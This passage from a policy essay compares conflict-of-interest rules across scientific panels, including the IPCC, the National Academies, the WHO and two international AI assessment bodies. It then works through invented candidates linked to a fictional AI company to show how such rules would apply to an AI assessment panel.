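The governments concerned would have to agree to any reform, and they have struggled to agree on even smaller steps. At Hangzhou the United Kingdom objected to admitting the Gas Exporting Countries Forum as an observer organisation, a status that would let it nominate authors. Saudi Arabia responded by objecting to the other 16 applicants. The United Kingdom gave way but backed a Swiss call for guidelines on conflicts of interest, which Saudi Arabia opposed.

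In March 2026 the United Kingdom proposed a rule that government representatives who accompany Bureau members to meetings attend only as observers. The Bureau's list of topics for review, IPCC (2026), includes a clearer definition of a conflict of interest and remedies other than exclusion. Neither proposal would require delegates to disclose anything.

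## How other scientific panels handle conflicts, including those on AI

Like the IPCC, most scientific panels rely on experts to report their own interests, and most let people with conflicts of interest take part in some circumstances. They differ more over who judges the conflicts and how much the public learns about them. For example, the US National Academies publish their experts' relevant ties in every report, while the IPCC keeps nearly all of its authors' declarations confidential.

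The two international bodies that assess AI have much less detailed conflict-of-interest rules. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI must disclose their conflicts, but the panel's founding resolution does not specify who reads the disclosures. The International AI Safety Report has a principle of openness about contributors' interests but no procedure for applying it.

### The US National Academies

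Under the National Academies' 2025 policy, people cannot serve on a committee if its work could directly and predictably affect the finances of an organisation that currently employs them, pays them as a consultant or has them as a director. A board seat or work as an expert witness disqualifies them even if it is unpaid.

Research funding from such an organisation also counts, unless the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication. Ruth Adeyemi, the hypothetical metallurgist, might show that the hydrogen supplier funded her laboratory without such restrictions. But her consultancy with a steelmaker would probably keep her off a committee on cleaning up the steel industry.

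The Academies can make an exception if a conflict is "unavoidable", meaning they could not find anyone else with the specific expertise who is available and has no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the committee's report.

This test is clearer than the IPCC's "unique contribution". It is also easier to meet, because the Academies only need to have looked for someone equally qualified and found no one, without proving that no such person exists anywhere in the world.

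The Academies treat campaign groups more leniently. If an organisation has taken a public position on a central issue but has no financial stake in it, its employees must disclose the tie but can still serve. A Greenpeace employee could normally join an energy committee if she was open to changing her mind, while an oil company's economist might be disqualified. The IPCC's policy treats the two much more alike. The Academies' approach is easier to apply because money is easier to trace than loyalty to a cause, but it leaves other committee members to correct for the campaigner's commitments.

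In each report, the Academies list members' relevant ties and any publications or public statements from the past five years in which a member took a position on a central issue. A reader who suspects that a chapter favours its authors' views can at least look up those views.

The National Academies reached their current policy gradually. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reported in 2017 that the Academies would start printing conflicts of interest in their reports, after it emerged that committee members had not disclosed relationships with industry. In 2021 POGO, citing its own investigation and reporting by Kaiser Health News, argued that undisclosed conflicts had compromised the Academies' advice and that a new policy adopted that September was still too weak. The Academies have since revised the policy again. Their experience suggests that a strict definition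 is of limited use if people leave things off the form, and that published declarations help because outsiders can check them.

The Academies also let employees of a study's sponsor serve on the committee only if they bring unique expertise or perspective, have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject, and would not compromise the committee's independence or appear to. According to the policy, scientists at government laboratories often meet these conditions, while senior officials in policy-making roles do not. The IPCC, which governments fund, has no such rule.

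### The World Health Organization and other models

In 2011, the IPCC's task group surveyed other organisations and found that few international scientific assessments had a formal conflict-of-interest policy. Its main example of an organisation that had one was the WHO. The task group's background paper describes how the WHO's system worked at the time.

A "responsible officer" on the WHO's staff read each expert's declaration and consulted the lawyers if in doubt. If an interest was, or might be, significant, the officer met the head of the technical unit and other staff to assess it fully. They could publish the interest and let the expert take full part, or exclude the expert from some or all of the work.

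The staff were more independent than an IPCC bureau because they did not write the experts' conclusions or serve on an author team with them. But they had a reason to be lenient, since an officer who needs a specialist for next month's meeting will not want to lose one.

The WHO also had two rules for the group as a whole. Generally, only experts without declared interests could chair it, and no more than half of its members could have a declared interest, real or perceived. The limit on members made it unlikely that people with interests would dominate, even if staff had judged each of them too leniently. Under the same limit, up to seven of a chapter's 14 lead authors could have declared interests.

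The IPCC has no such limit. The limit is crude because it counts a small research grant the same as a career at an oil company. It could also discourage disclosure, since a team that already has seven authors with interests would be better off if the eighth did not disclose theirs.

Other organisations in the survey chose different judges:

- At the UK's Royal Society, members of a working group discussed potential conflicts at their first meeting and the chair decided. Members of the public could make an appointment to read the declarations.
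- At the Royal Dutch Academy of Sciences, a supervisor weighed the risk and the possible damage to the work's credibility.
- The head of UNEP decided for the scientific panel that advises the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund.
- The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which is not a scientific panel, had an ethics committee made up of six of its board members. The committee could grant a waiver, which went into the minutes of the meeting.

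The Global Fund's waivers could be partial, for example allowing someone to present technical information but not to make recommendations. A similar arrangement would suit a company engineer whose technical knowledge a chapter needs.

The task group sorted these systems into two kinds. In a balancing system, such as the WHO's, the people deciding weigh an expert's value against the conflict. In a waiver system, such as the Global Fund's, a conflict excludes the expert unless somebody grants an exception. These defaults differ, so the task group seems too quick to suggest that the difference between the systems "may be more semantic than real". A waiver system requires somebody to make the case for keeping an oil-company author, who might stay under a balancing system simply because no one argued for removal.

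The InterAcademy Partnership asks much less of its experts. The academy that nominates a candidate answers a four-question checklist, which it does not have to send back, and the candidate signs a short statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The Partnership argues that the nominating academy knows the candidate best, but the academy also has a reason to want its candidate accepted. Nobody has to keep a record of the answers. Two co-presidents of the InterAcademy Council signed the policy, and this is the organisation that told the IPCC in 2010 to adopt a rigorous policy with disclosure forms. The Partnership's study panels are smaller than an IPCC assessment, which may justify less paperwork, but not the lack of any declaration that someone could check later.

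The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments, is the panel most similar to the IPCC. Its member governments also decide its conflict-of-interest rules in plenary session, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. IPBES took up the subject much earlier in its existence than the IPCC did. UNEP's *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* (2012), a document for the first IPBES session, already included a disclosure form. IPBES could therefore discuss the rules before it had any authors who might have to leave, which the IPCC could not do in 2011.

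### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 unpaid members serve for three years and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" with their nomination. Members must keep their disclosures up to date. Conflicts can include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect someone's impartiality or independence.

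A June 2025 draft of this paragraph (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. In the next draft (United Nations, 2025), negotiators strengthened the paragraph by making disclosure compulsory but weakened it by dropping those words.

The change matters because candidates now have to disclose conflicts rather than interests. Someone who advises an AI company but sincerely believes this does not affect her judgment could decide she has nothing to report. The IPCC's original three-question form had the same flaw. The phrase "may affect" broadens the UN's disclosure duty, but candidates still make the first decision about whether they have a conflict.

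The resolution does not assign anyone to judge the disclosures, require the UN to publish them or set out what happens if there is a conflict. It does bar UN employees from the panel and allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The affiliation limit stops any one company from having a large share of the seats, but it does not limit the number of members from the industry as a whole. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

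Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies. But they could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out its procedures. The IPCC's leaders mostly judge one another's conflicts of interest under rules that governments wrote, while the AI panel's leaders will have to write rules that also apply to them.

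Candidates applied in the autumn of 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an application form and a CV of no more than three pages, and listed expertise, a range of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance as the selection criteria. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, or about 65 for each place. Many were presumably unsuitable, but with so many to choose from, the UN would often have found it hard to show that a conflict was unavoidable in the National Academies' sense.

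Ukraine publicly raised a potential conflict of interest when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained and expressed "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's representative alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates on the Secretary-General's list. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object, so the complaint alone is weak evidence of a conflict. But the UN did not have to publish the expert's disclosure, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether it covered the alleged links or whether anyone investigated them.

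### The UN's general rules for experts

Older rules fill some of the gaps in the resolution. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) bases the panel's independence on its members' status as UN "experts on mission". Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. Members also come under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), which apply to all such experts, including human rights rapporteurs and members of the International Law Commission.

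Under these regulations, an expert may not help manage, or hold a financial interest in, a business or other organisation if the expert or the organisation could benefit from the expert's position at the UN. An expert in that situation must dispose of the interest or formally withdraw from the matter concerned. The Secretary-General decides whether there is a conflict, in consultation with whoever appointed the expert. According to the official commentary, the Secretary-General or the appointing authority can end an expert's assignment.

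On paper, the AI panel therefore has someone to rule on conflicts, two remedies and a sanction. But experts must file a financial statement only if the Secretary-General asks for one, and the statement is confidential. In its short passage on independence, the panel does not mention whether anyone has been asked for one. The appointing authority is the General Assembly, which includes every member state, and the regulations do not explain how the Secretary-General would consult it about an individual expert's shares.

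Suppose a panel member owns shares in a company that sells AI models and works there as a researcher. If the company could benefit from her place on the panel, she would have to sell the shares or stay out of the matter. The regulations are much less clear about what she must do as an employee, because she is not a manager and a salary may or may not be a "financial interest" in the company. The commentary accepts that part-time experts will probably have other jobs and only asks them to make sure that these are compatible with their UN role.

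Another rule bans experts from accepting outside payment for work that is part of their UN duties. Read literally, it would stop her employer from paying her for the days she spends drafting the panel's report, and a university from paying a professor for the same work. The UN can hardly have meant that for a panel whose members it does not pay, so the panel needs rules written for its own circumstances.

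The regulations go further than the IPCC's policy in one respect, because they tell experts to avoid public statements that might reflect badly on their impartiality and let the UN decide which statements do. The IPCC treats an author's strong public opinions as a question of bias, to be handled by balancing the team. The UN's rule could restrain a member who announces the panel's conclusions in advance, but it could also be used against a scientist who criticises a powerful company or government.

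Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, soon after the report itself was published, that the report does not establish the panel's independence. They objected that it contains no declarations of members' interests. It names the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits how much each gave and on what conditions. They stressed that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

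Their criticism is mostly fair, although it overlooks the rules in the 2002 regulations. The report's list of members gives each person's country but not their employer, so readers cannot tell from it which members work for AI companies. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and to have a standing conflict-of-interest committee and recusal rules. They point to the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, and to the WHO, which discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports.

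They also complain that the report gives more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the research interests of some prominent members. In the IPCC's terms, this is a complaint about bias. The panel would do better to explain how it chose its topics, as they also recommend, because publishing members' shareholdings would not address the complaint.

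The panel faces less risk of governments editing its text. According to the UN, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so it has no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval sessions. The staff who help with drafting belong to a UN secretariat but answer to the panel on the content of its reports.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a separate assessment of what general-purpose AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government commissioned it and provides the secretariat. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN's panel.

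The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the report's principles and procedures. Reports "should be transparent" about their contributors' interests, but the document does not provide for a disclosure form, define a conflict, assign anyone to judge one or set a rule on recusal. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say over the text, and the secretariat publishes the contributors' names.

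These procedures applied to the first report, and the document called for a review before any further reports. According to the UK government (2025), the final version, published in January 2025, followed the procedures. The only change recorded by July 2025 on the government's web page for the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was an updated list of advisory panel members.

In practice, the report shows contributors' interests by giving their affiliations. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists an institution for nearly every writer. This is useful, and more than readers get from the UN panel's list of members, but it does not reveal shares, consulting fees or research grants. Two writers are listed only as "Independent", so readers cannot tell who, if anyone, pays them.

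The affiliations can also leave out the timing of a job. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) notes that one senior adviser contributed before joining Meta, and another before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. It was right to include these notes, but they don't show whether either adviser had applied for the new post while working on the report. The IPCC's policy counts a pending job application as an interest. There may have been no overlap.

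The project does limit the role of AI companies. None of the writers of the 2026 edition lists a leading AI developer as their affiliation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 organisations that reviewed a draft as industry representatives, and the writing team used reviewers' comments where it saw fit. The companies could therefore contribute what they knew without controlling the text, as oil-company engineers could if the IPCC used them only as reviewers. But unlike the IPCC's procedures, the project's do not require the team to publish the comments and its replies, so outsiders may be unable to see what the companies asked for.

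Governments also have only an advisory role. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an expert panel that comments on drafts. Some nominees hold government posts. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists Canada's chief science adviser, for example. If members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and those who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. In Berlin in 2014, by contrast, a single government could get a sentence removed from the IPCC's summary.

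This gives the Chair a lot of power, and the procedures do not name anyone to examine the Chair's own interests. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that works on AI safety, the subject of the report. He discloses this post among his affiliations, and it need not be a conflict. At the IPCC, though, a committee would have had to consider it before he could be elected.

### Where the IPCC is typical and where it is unusual

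The table sets out the main rules. Those for the WHO are the ones that the task group described in 2011.

| | Who discloses | What they disclose | What the public sees | Who judges | What happens if there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff | Significant and relevant current interests | Only the conflicts of authors who stay under the exception | Working Group bureaux for authors; a committee of mostly elected leaders for the leadership | The person resolves it or leaves; an author may stay for a unique contribution |
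| National Academies | Members of committees that produce findings or advice | Current financial interests; relevant ties, publications and statements from the past five years | Relevant ties, publications and statements, in each report | The Academies | Exclusion, unless the conflict is unavoidable |
| WHO (2011) | Expert advisers | Interests relevant to the work, and four years of employment and research support | Significant interests of experts who take full part | Staff | Full participation with disclosure, partial exclusion or total exclusion |
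| InterAcademy Partnership | Members of study panels | A statement that they have no unacceptable conflict | No rule | The nominating academy at first, then the Partnership | Case by case |
| UN AI panel | Candidates and members | All conflicts of interest | No duty to publish | The Secretary-General, under general UN rules | The member disposes of the interest or withdraws from the matter |
| International AI Safety Report | No formal duty | Affiliations, in practice | Names and affiliations | Nobody named; the Chair picks the writers | No rule |

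The IPCC's basic method is conventional. Nearly all the policies its task group examined let people decide which of their interests were relevant. They generally required a declaration before the work began and an update every year. Allowing some people with conflicts to take part was also fairly standard, so critics who regard any exception as a scandal are asking for more than most scientific bodies require.

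Confidentiality was common in 2011 too, but it looks more old-fashioned now that the National Academies publish their members' relevant ties.

The IPCC is more unusual in who judges conflicts. Most of the bodies in the task group's survey gave the decision to staff, a senior official or the chair of the group. Only the Global Fund had a committee like the IPCC's, with six members drawn from the board that oversees the fund. The elected members of the IPCC's committee help lead the assessment, and the committee reviews their own declarations.

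It also defines a conflict very widely but gives very little guidance on how to apply the definition. The WHO's definition was also wide, but its staff could publish an expert's interest or exclude the expert from part of the work, and the limit of half the team applied whatever they decided. An IPCC bureau that clears an author need not do anything more, however many of the author's colleagues also have interests in the subject.

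## Applying the IPCC rules to a standing AI assessment body

An international AI assessment body could use much of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy unchanged. Its definition of a conflict covers a researcher who owns shares in an AI company, and its disclosure form would reveal the shares. The policy is less helpful with people who depend on a company for computing power or access to its models. An AI body would have many such candidates and could not reject them all, because they include some of the people who know the technology best.

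### How AI differs from climate science

Scientists can measure the climate without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about the most capable AI models is inside the companies that build them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders who test only a finished model miss a lot. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and many depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it tests AI models and wants access inside AI companies itself, but the experience of METR, another non-profit evaluator, supports the argument.

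For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it a wide range of unpublished information, but METR could disclose only the information they approved. METR later studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

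In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons. But a body that assessed only published research, as the IPCC does, could cite METR's conclusions without being able to check most of the evidence for them. It would be tempted to recruit people who had seen that evidence, and those people have ties to the companies.

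Staff of AI companies also tend to own part of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI was dropping a rule that staff work there for six months before any of their shares vested, or became their own. The industry standard had been a year. A recent hire may therefore already have a personal stake in the company's success. Charities can receive shares too. According to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, Anthropic offered to match its employees' donations of up to a quarter of their equity grants.

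Governments usually pay for the powerful computers that climate modellers need, but researchers who study the leading AI models often need the developers' help. METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that AI companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in December 2026, for which OpenAI covers the cost of computing and decides whether to grant any further access. A university professor would need the company's consent to examine an unreleased model, just as a non-profit research laboratory like Transluce does.

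The evidence also changes within months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, updated the company's earlier assessment that its Astra model might reach a critical level of ability in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. An author's interests can become relevant just as fast. A grant from a developer might be irrelevant to a chapter in March but important by June, if the developer has since released a model that the chapter has to assess.

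### Seven candidates for one chapter

Suppose an AI assessment body adopts the IPCC's policy and form unchanged. It is choosing authors for a chapter on how well developers control their most capable models. One of these developers is Northlake, an invented private company whose shares are worth $250 each. Seven invented people with links to Northlake are candidates.

| Candidate | Interest | Place on the IPCC form |
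|---|---|---|
| Northlake employee | A salary of $400,000 and 8,000 unvested shares, worth $2 million | Employment; investments |
| Former employee who kept her shares | 6,000 shares, worth $1.5 million | Investments |
| Former employee who sold his | Left three months ago, sold 6,000 shares and put the $1.5 million in a global share fund | None |
| Professor | $600,000 a year in computing credits from Northlake, which cover 80 per cent of her group's computing | Research support |
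| Campaigner | Works for a group that gets $2 million of its $5 million budget from a foundation with $300 million in Northlake shares | Employment; the guidance also covers funders' interests |
| Scientist at a government AI institute | A salary of $160,000 and a pending application for a $480,000 job at Northlake | Non-financial interests; the last general question |
| Outside evaluator | Free workspace, computing and access to unreleased models | Research support; the last general question |

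### Shares, past jobs and job applications

The Northlake employee has a conflict of interest on any sensible reading of the policy. Unlike most salaried oil-company economists, she could make a direct and material gain, because a chapter that added 1 per cent to Northlake's value would make her shares worth $20,000 more. Although she does not own the shares yet, they are a current interest, like a pending job application, because Northlake has already promised them to her if she stays. The policy's exclusion of interests that may arise in the future therefore does not cover them.

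The IPCC's remedies would hardly help her. She cannot sell shares that have not vested, so she would have to resign and lose $2 million. If she instead stayed out of every discussion that could affect Northlake or its competitors, she would have little left to write. The body would have to exclude her unless it judged her contribution unique.

The former employee who kept her shares has an equally clear conflict, because her job is a past interest but the shares are a current one. She could resolve it by selling them, but Northlake is a private company and she may have to wait until it permits a sale. In that case, her old employer would in effect decide when she could become an author.

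The former employee who sold his shares can probably join at once, since the policy sets no waiting period and the form does not ask about past jobs. If he had signed an agreement not to criticise Northlake, he would need to disclose it, because it is a current obligation and could impair his objectivity more than the money he has already made from the shares.

His global share fund falls under the IPCC's exemption for diversified funds. This exemption matters more for AI than for climate change because large technology companies make up a good part of many such funds. If a fifth of his fund is in companies with a big stake in AI, he has $300,000 invested in the industry. Someone with $200,000 in a technology fund that is 60 per cent AI companies has only $120,000 invested in the industry, but would probably have to declare the fund because it is not broadly diversified.

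The exemption is still sensible. If the chapter moved the price of every AI share by 1 per cent, his fund would gain or lose $3,000, or 0.2 per cent of its value. An AI body could keep the rule and state that technology-focused funds do not qualify, which people must infer from the IPCC's wording.

The government scientist has a public salary and no shares, so she would be an easy case if she had not applied for a job at a company her chapter will assess. The job pays three times as much as her current one, and a favourable chapter could help her get it. She has to withdraw either the job application or her candidacy for the chapter. The policy would let her apply again the day after the report came out. It also has no rule on what she should do if the chapter assesses her own institute's tests.

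### Computing credits and a funder's shares

The professor must declare her computing credits, because the form's question on research support covers equipment and facilities as well as money. It is unclear whether the credits amount to a conflict. Losing them would take away 80 per cent of her computing and stop much of her group's research, so the fear of embarrassing Northlake could well impair her objectivity. But on the narrow reading of the policy she has no conflict, because a favourable chapter would bring her no personal gain.

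The answer should depend on how easily Northlake can stop the credits. If it has committed them for three years and has no say over what she publishes, it has little influence over her until the renewal. If it can cancel them at a month's notice, she depends on its goodwill. The US National Academies make a similar distinction between restricted and unrestricted research funding. An AI body could also set a threshold, such as presuming a conflict when the company under assessment supplies more than half of a group's computing. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives more guidance than the word "significant".

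The campaigner's group wants stricter regulation of AI. She has to declare her job and, if she knows about them, her funder's shares. The two interests conflict, since strict regulation would be a success for her group but could cost her funder a lot of money. They may not cancel out, because she could support strict rules in general and still go easy on Northlake, perhaps by presenting its safeguards as the standard its competitors should meet.

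The policy has no guidance on interests that could bias the same person in opposite directions. On the broad reading, her job alone would give her a conflict of interest, just as a Greenpeace employee would have one when assessing energy policy. The foundation's shares would then matter mainly if the body wanted to keep her and had to decide which passages she could write.

### The evaluator who needs access

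The outside evaluator is the hardest case. Northlake does not pay her, but it could end her access, which her organisation needs for its main work. Real evaluators work under similar terms.

Anthropic's announcement states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given a six-person team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. Whether a team in that position is operationally independent is debatable.

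OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's account gives its terms in some detail:

- Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can tell the public if they significantly affected its conclusions.
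- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

An evaluator with such terms would answer "Yes" to the question on research support in the IPCC's form, because that question covers premises and equipment. Her access does not fit neatly under any heading. One question covers people whose IPCC work would give them proprietary information, but she would already have such information when she joined. She would have to describe her access under the last general question.

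The definition does not settle whether she has a conflict of interest either. On the broad reading, the risk of losing access could significantly impair her objectivity, but on the narrow one she has nothing material to gain. Payment would make a conflict easier to establish. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would remove the payment, but the evaluator would still depend on the company for access.

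Evaluators have contradicted or criticized companies that give them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Apollo has complained publicly that OpenAI narrowed the scope of Apollo's four-month project, which may leave the project's main questions unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

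This is good evidence that dependence on access does not stop evaluators from disagreeing publicly. But it does not clear the candidate, because the policy does not consider whether a person can stay objective despite a conflict. Outsiders also hear only about the disagreements that evaluators choose to publish.

Access also means that an evaluator may know things she has promised not to reveal, a problem the IPCC has not faced to the same degree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Suppose the published research suggests that a safeguard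 works, but the evaluator has seen unpublished tests in which it failed. She can't cite the tests or honestly write as though she had never seen them. The best she can do is leave that passage to others, who may get it wrong if she can't tell them why she stepped aside.

An evaluator's owners can have a larger stake than its staff. Mowshowitz repeats a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. While an offer like that was open, anyone with shares in the evaluator would have had a current interest in staying on good terms with the buyer. After a refusal, a possible second bid would count as speculative under the IPCC's policy.

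### Published or confidential declarations

An AI body has a stronger case for publishing declarations than the IPCC does. Readers usually cannot look up the small shareholders of a private company such as Northlake in a register, and they cannot tell who supplies a professor's computing unless she mentions it in her papers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues have called on the UN's scientific panel on AI to publish full declarations. The body could give shareholdings in broad bands, such as $10,000 to $100,000, and leave out addresses and relatives' names. For evaluators, it could publish the terms of access, as Transluce did voluntarily.

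Authors would lose some privacy if their disclosures were published. Even if shareholdings were reported in bands, a large one could attract fraudsters or hostile journalists. The people who chose the authors would also have to defend each decision.

The more serious objection is that the best-informed people would refuse to take part. Those with the largest shareholdings have the most reason to refuse, but the conflict-of-interest rules would keep most of them off the author teams anyway. Professors and evaluators have less to lose from having their interests published, since they often acknowledge company support already. The body would probably still lose some good authors, such as consultants whose clients insist on secrecy, and it cannot know in advance how many.

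### Outside or inside judges

The IPCC's leaders mostly judge one another's conflicts of interest. This would be riskier in AI, where the leading researchers and the evaluators often know each other socially as well as professionally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but members of a committee drawn from the same circles would have to recuse themselves from many cases or judge their friends.

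Judges from outside AI, such as people who have handled conflicts of interest in medicine or auditing, would not belong to the small field whose members they judge. But they would know less about AI, and might not see why a professor who receives computing credits from one company has an interest in a passage about another company's chips. Technical advisers without a vote could explain such links, although the advisers would come from that same small field.

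Deciding who appoints the outsiders is harder. The governments that set up an AI body may want to protect their countries' AI companies, and could choose people who would judge those companies' staff leniently and foreigners strictly. Having several science academies appoint the outsiders for fixed terms would reduce this risk but not remove it. The companies should have no role in the appointments. OpenAI has good security reasons to screen Transluce's staff, but an AI body should not treat a company's approval as proof that an evaluator has no conflict of interest involving that company.

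### A cap on authors with declared interests

A cap on the number of members with declared interests protects the report when the people judging conflicts of interest are too lenient in individual cases. The World Health Organization's 2011 limit of half the group would be hard to use here because six of the seven candidates have something to declare, and a team of seven could include only three of them.

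A narrower cap would work better. The body could allow, say, no more than two authors in a chapter team of twelve to have shares in, work for or receive support from the same developer. Unlike the UN AI panel's limit on shared affiliations, this cap would also cover credits and access. The professor and the evaluator would therefore fill the two places open to authors with ties to Northlake.

Even a cap of two would sometimes exclude the best available person. If only five people in the world have studied a new kind of safeguard and one company supports all of them, the body would have to leave out three, though it could still consult them as reviewers. A cap could also lead companies to expect two places as a right, so the body should present it as a maximum that most chapters ought not to reach.

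### Company staff as witnesses

Under this arrangement, employees of AI companies would give evidence to the authors but would not write the report. The International AI Safety Report already does something similar by using companies as reviewers. The benefit is that authors without a stake hear from the people who built the systems and decide how much weight their evidence deserves. If the body published the questions and answers, readers could see what each company had told it.

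But a witness may not be free to speak. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee whose company had approved her evidence in advance would be little more than a spokesperson. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

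An AI assessment body could hear some witnesses in confidence and report publicly whenever a company refused to let someone speak. It could not protect a witness from dismissal, because that protection would require national law or a binding promise from the company.

Defenders of company authors can fairly say that a witness answers only the questions somebody thinks to ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who worked with the authors for a year would notice far more omissions than one who testified for an afternoon. The body could catch some of these omissions by inviting company staff to comment on every draft and publishing the comments with the authors' replies. It could also rely more on tests that outsiders can repeat, which Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face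 considers important alongside access.

Some expertise would still be lost, most of all in chapters on how companies train and monitor their models. That loss seems worth accepting, because shares give AI employees a more direct financial interest than an oil company's salaried economist normally has. A published exception could cover the rare employee whose knowledge nobody else can supply.

### A waiting period after employment

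A waiting period would close the gap that lets the former employee join three months after leaving Northlake. If it lasted a year, he would have to wait another nine months before writing about the company. The idea should be familiar in the industry, since OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The drawback is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Some of what he knows about Northlake's safeguards would be outdated after a year, when he could use it. A period of three or five years would leave the body with former employees who knew mainly about obsolete models.

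The rule would also apply to people who left a company because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They may be the most candid experts available, and their former employer would be glad to see them excluded. But the body cannot easily make an exception for critics, because grievances may bias them as much as loyalty biases others. It would be fairer to apply the same one-year wait to everyone, limit it to passages about the former employer and its direct competitors, and let people give evidence as witnesses in the meantime. The body could then publish the past job for another four years, in line with the National Academies' five-year disclosure rule.

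None of this covers jobs that authors take after the assessment. An author who hopes to work for Northlake has a reason to please it even if she has not applied. The body could ask authors to wait six months after publication before accepting a job at a company they assessed. It would have trouble enforcing this against unpaid volunteers, and the government scientist might well refuse to give up the chance of tripling her salary.

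### Faster updates

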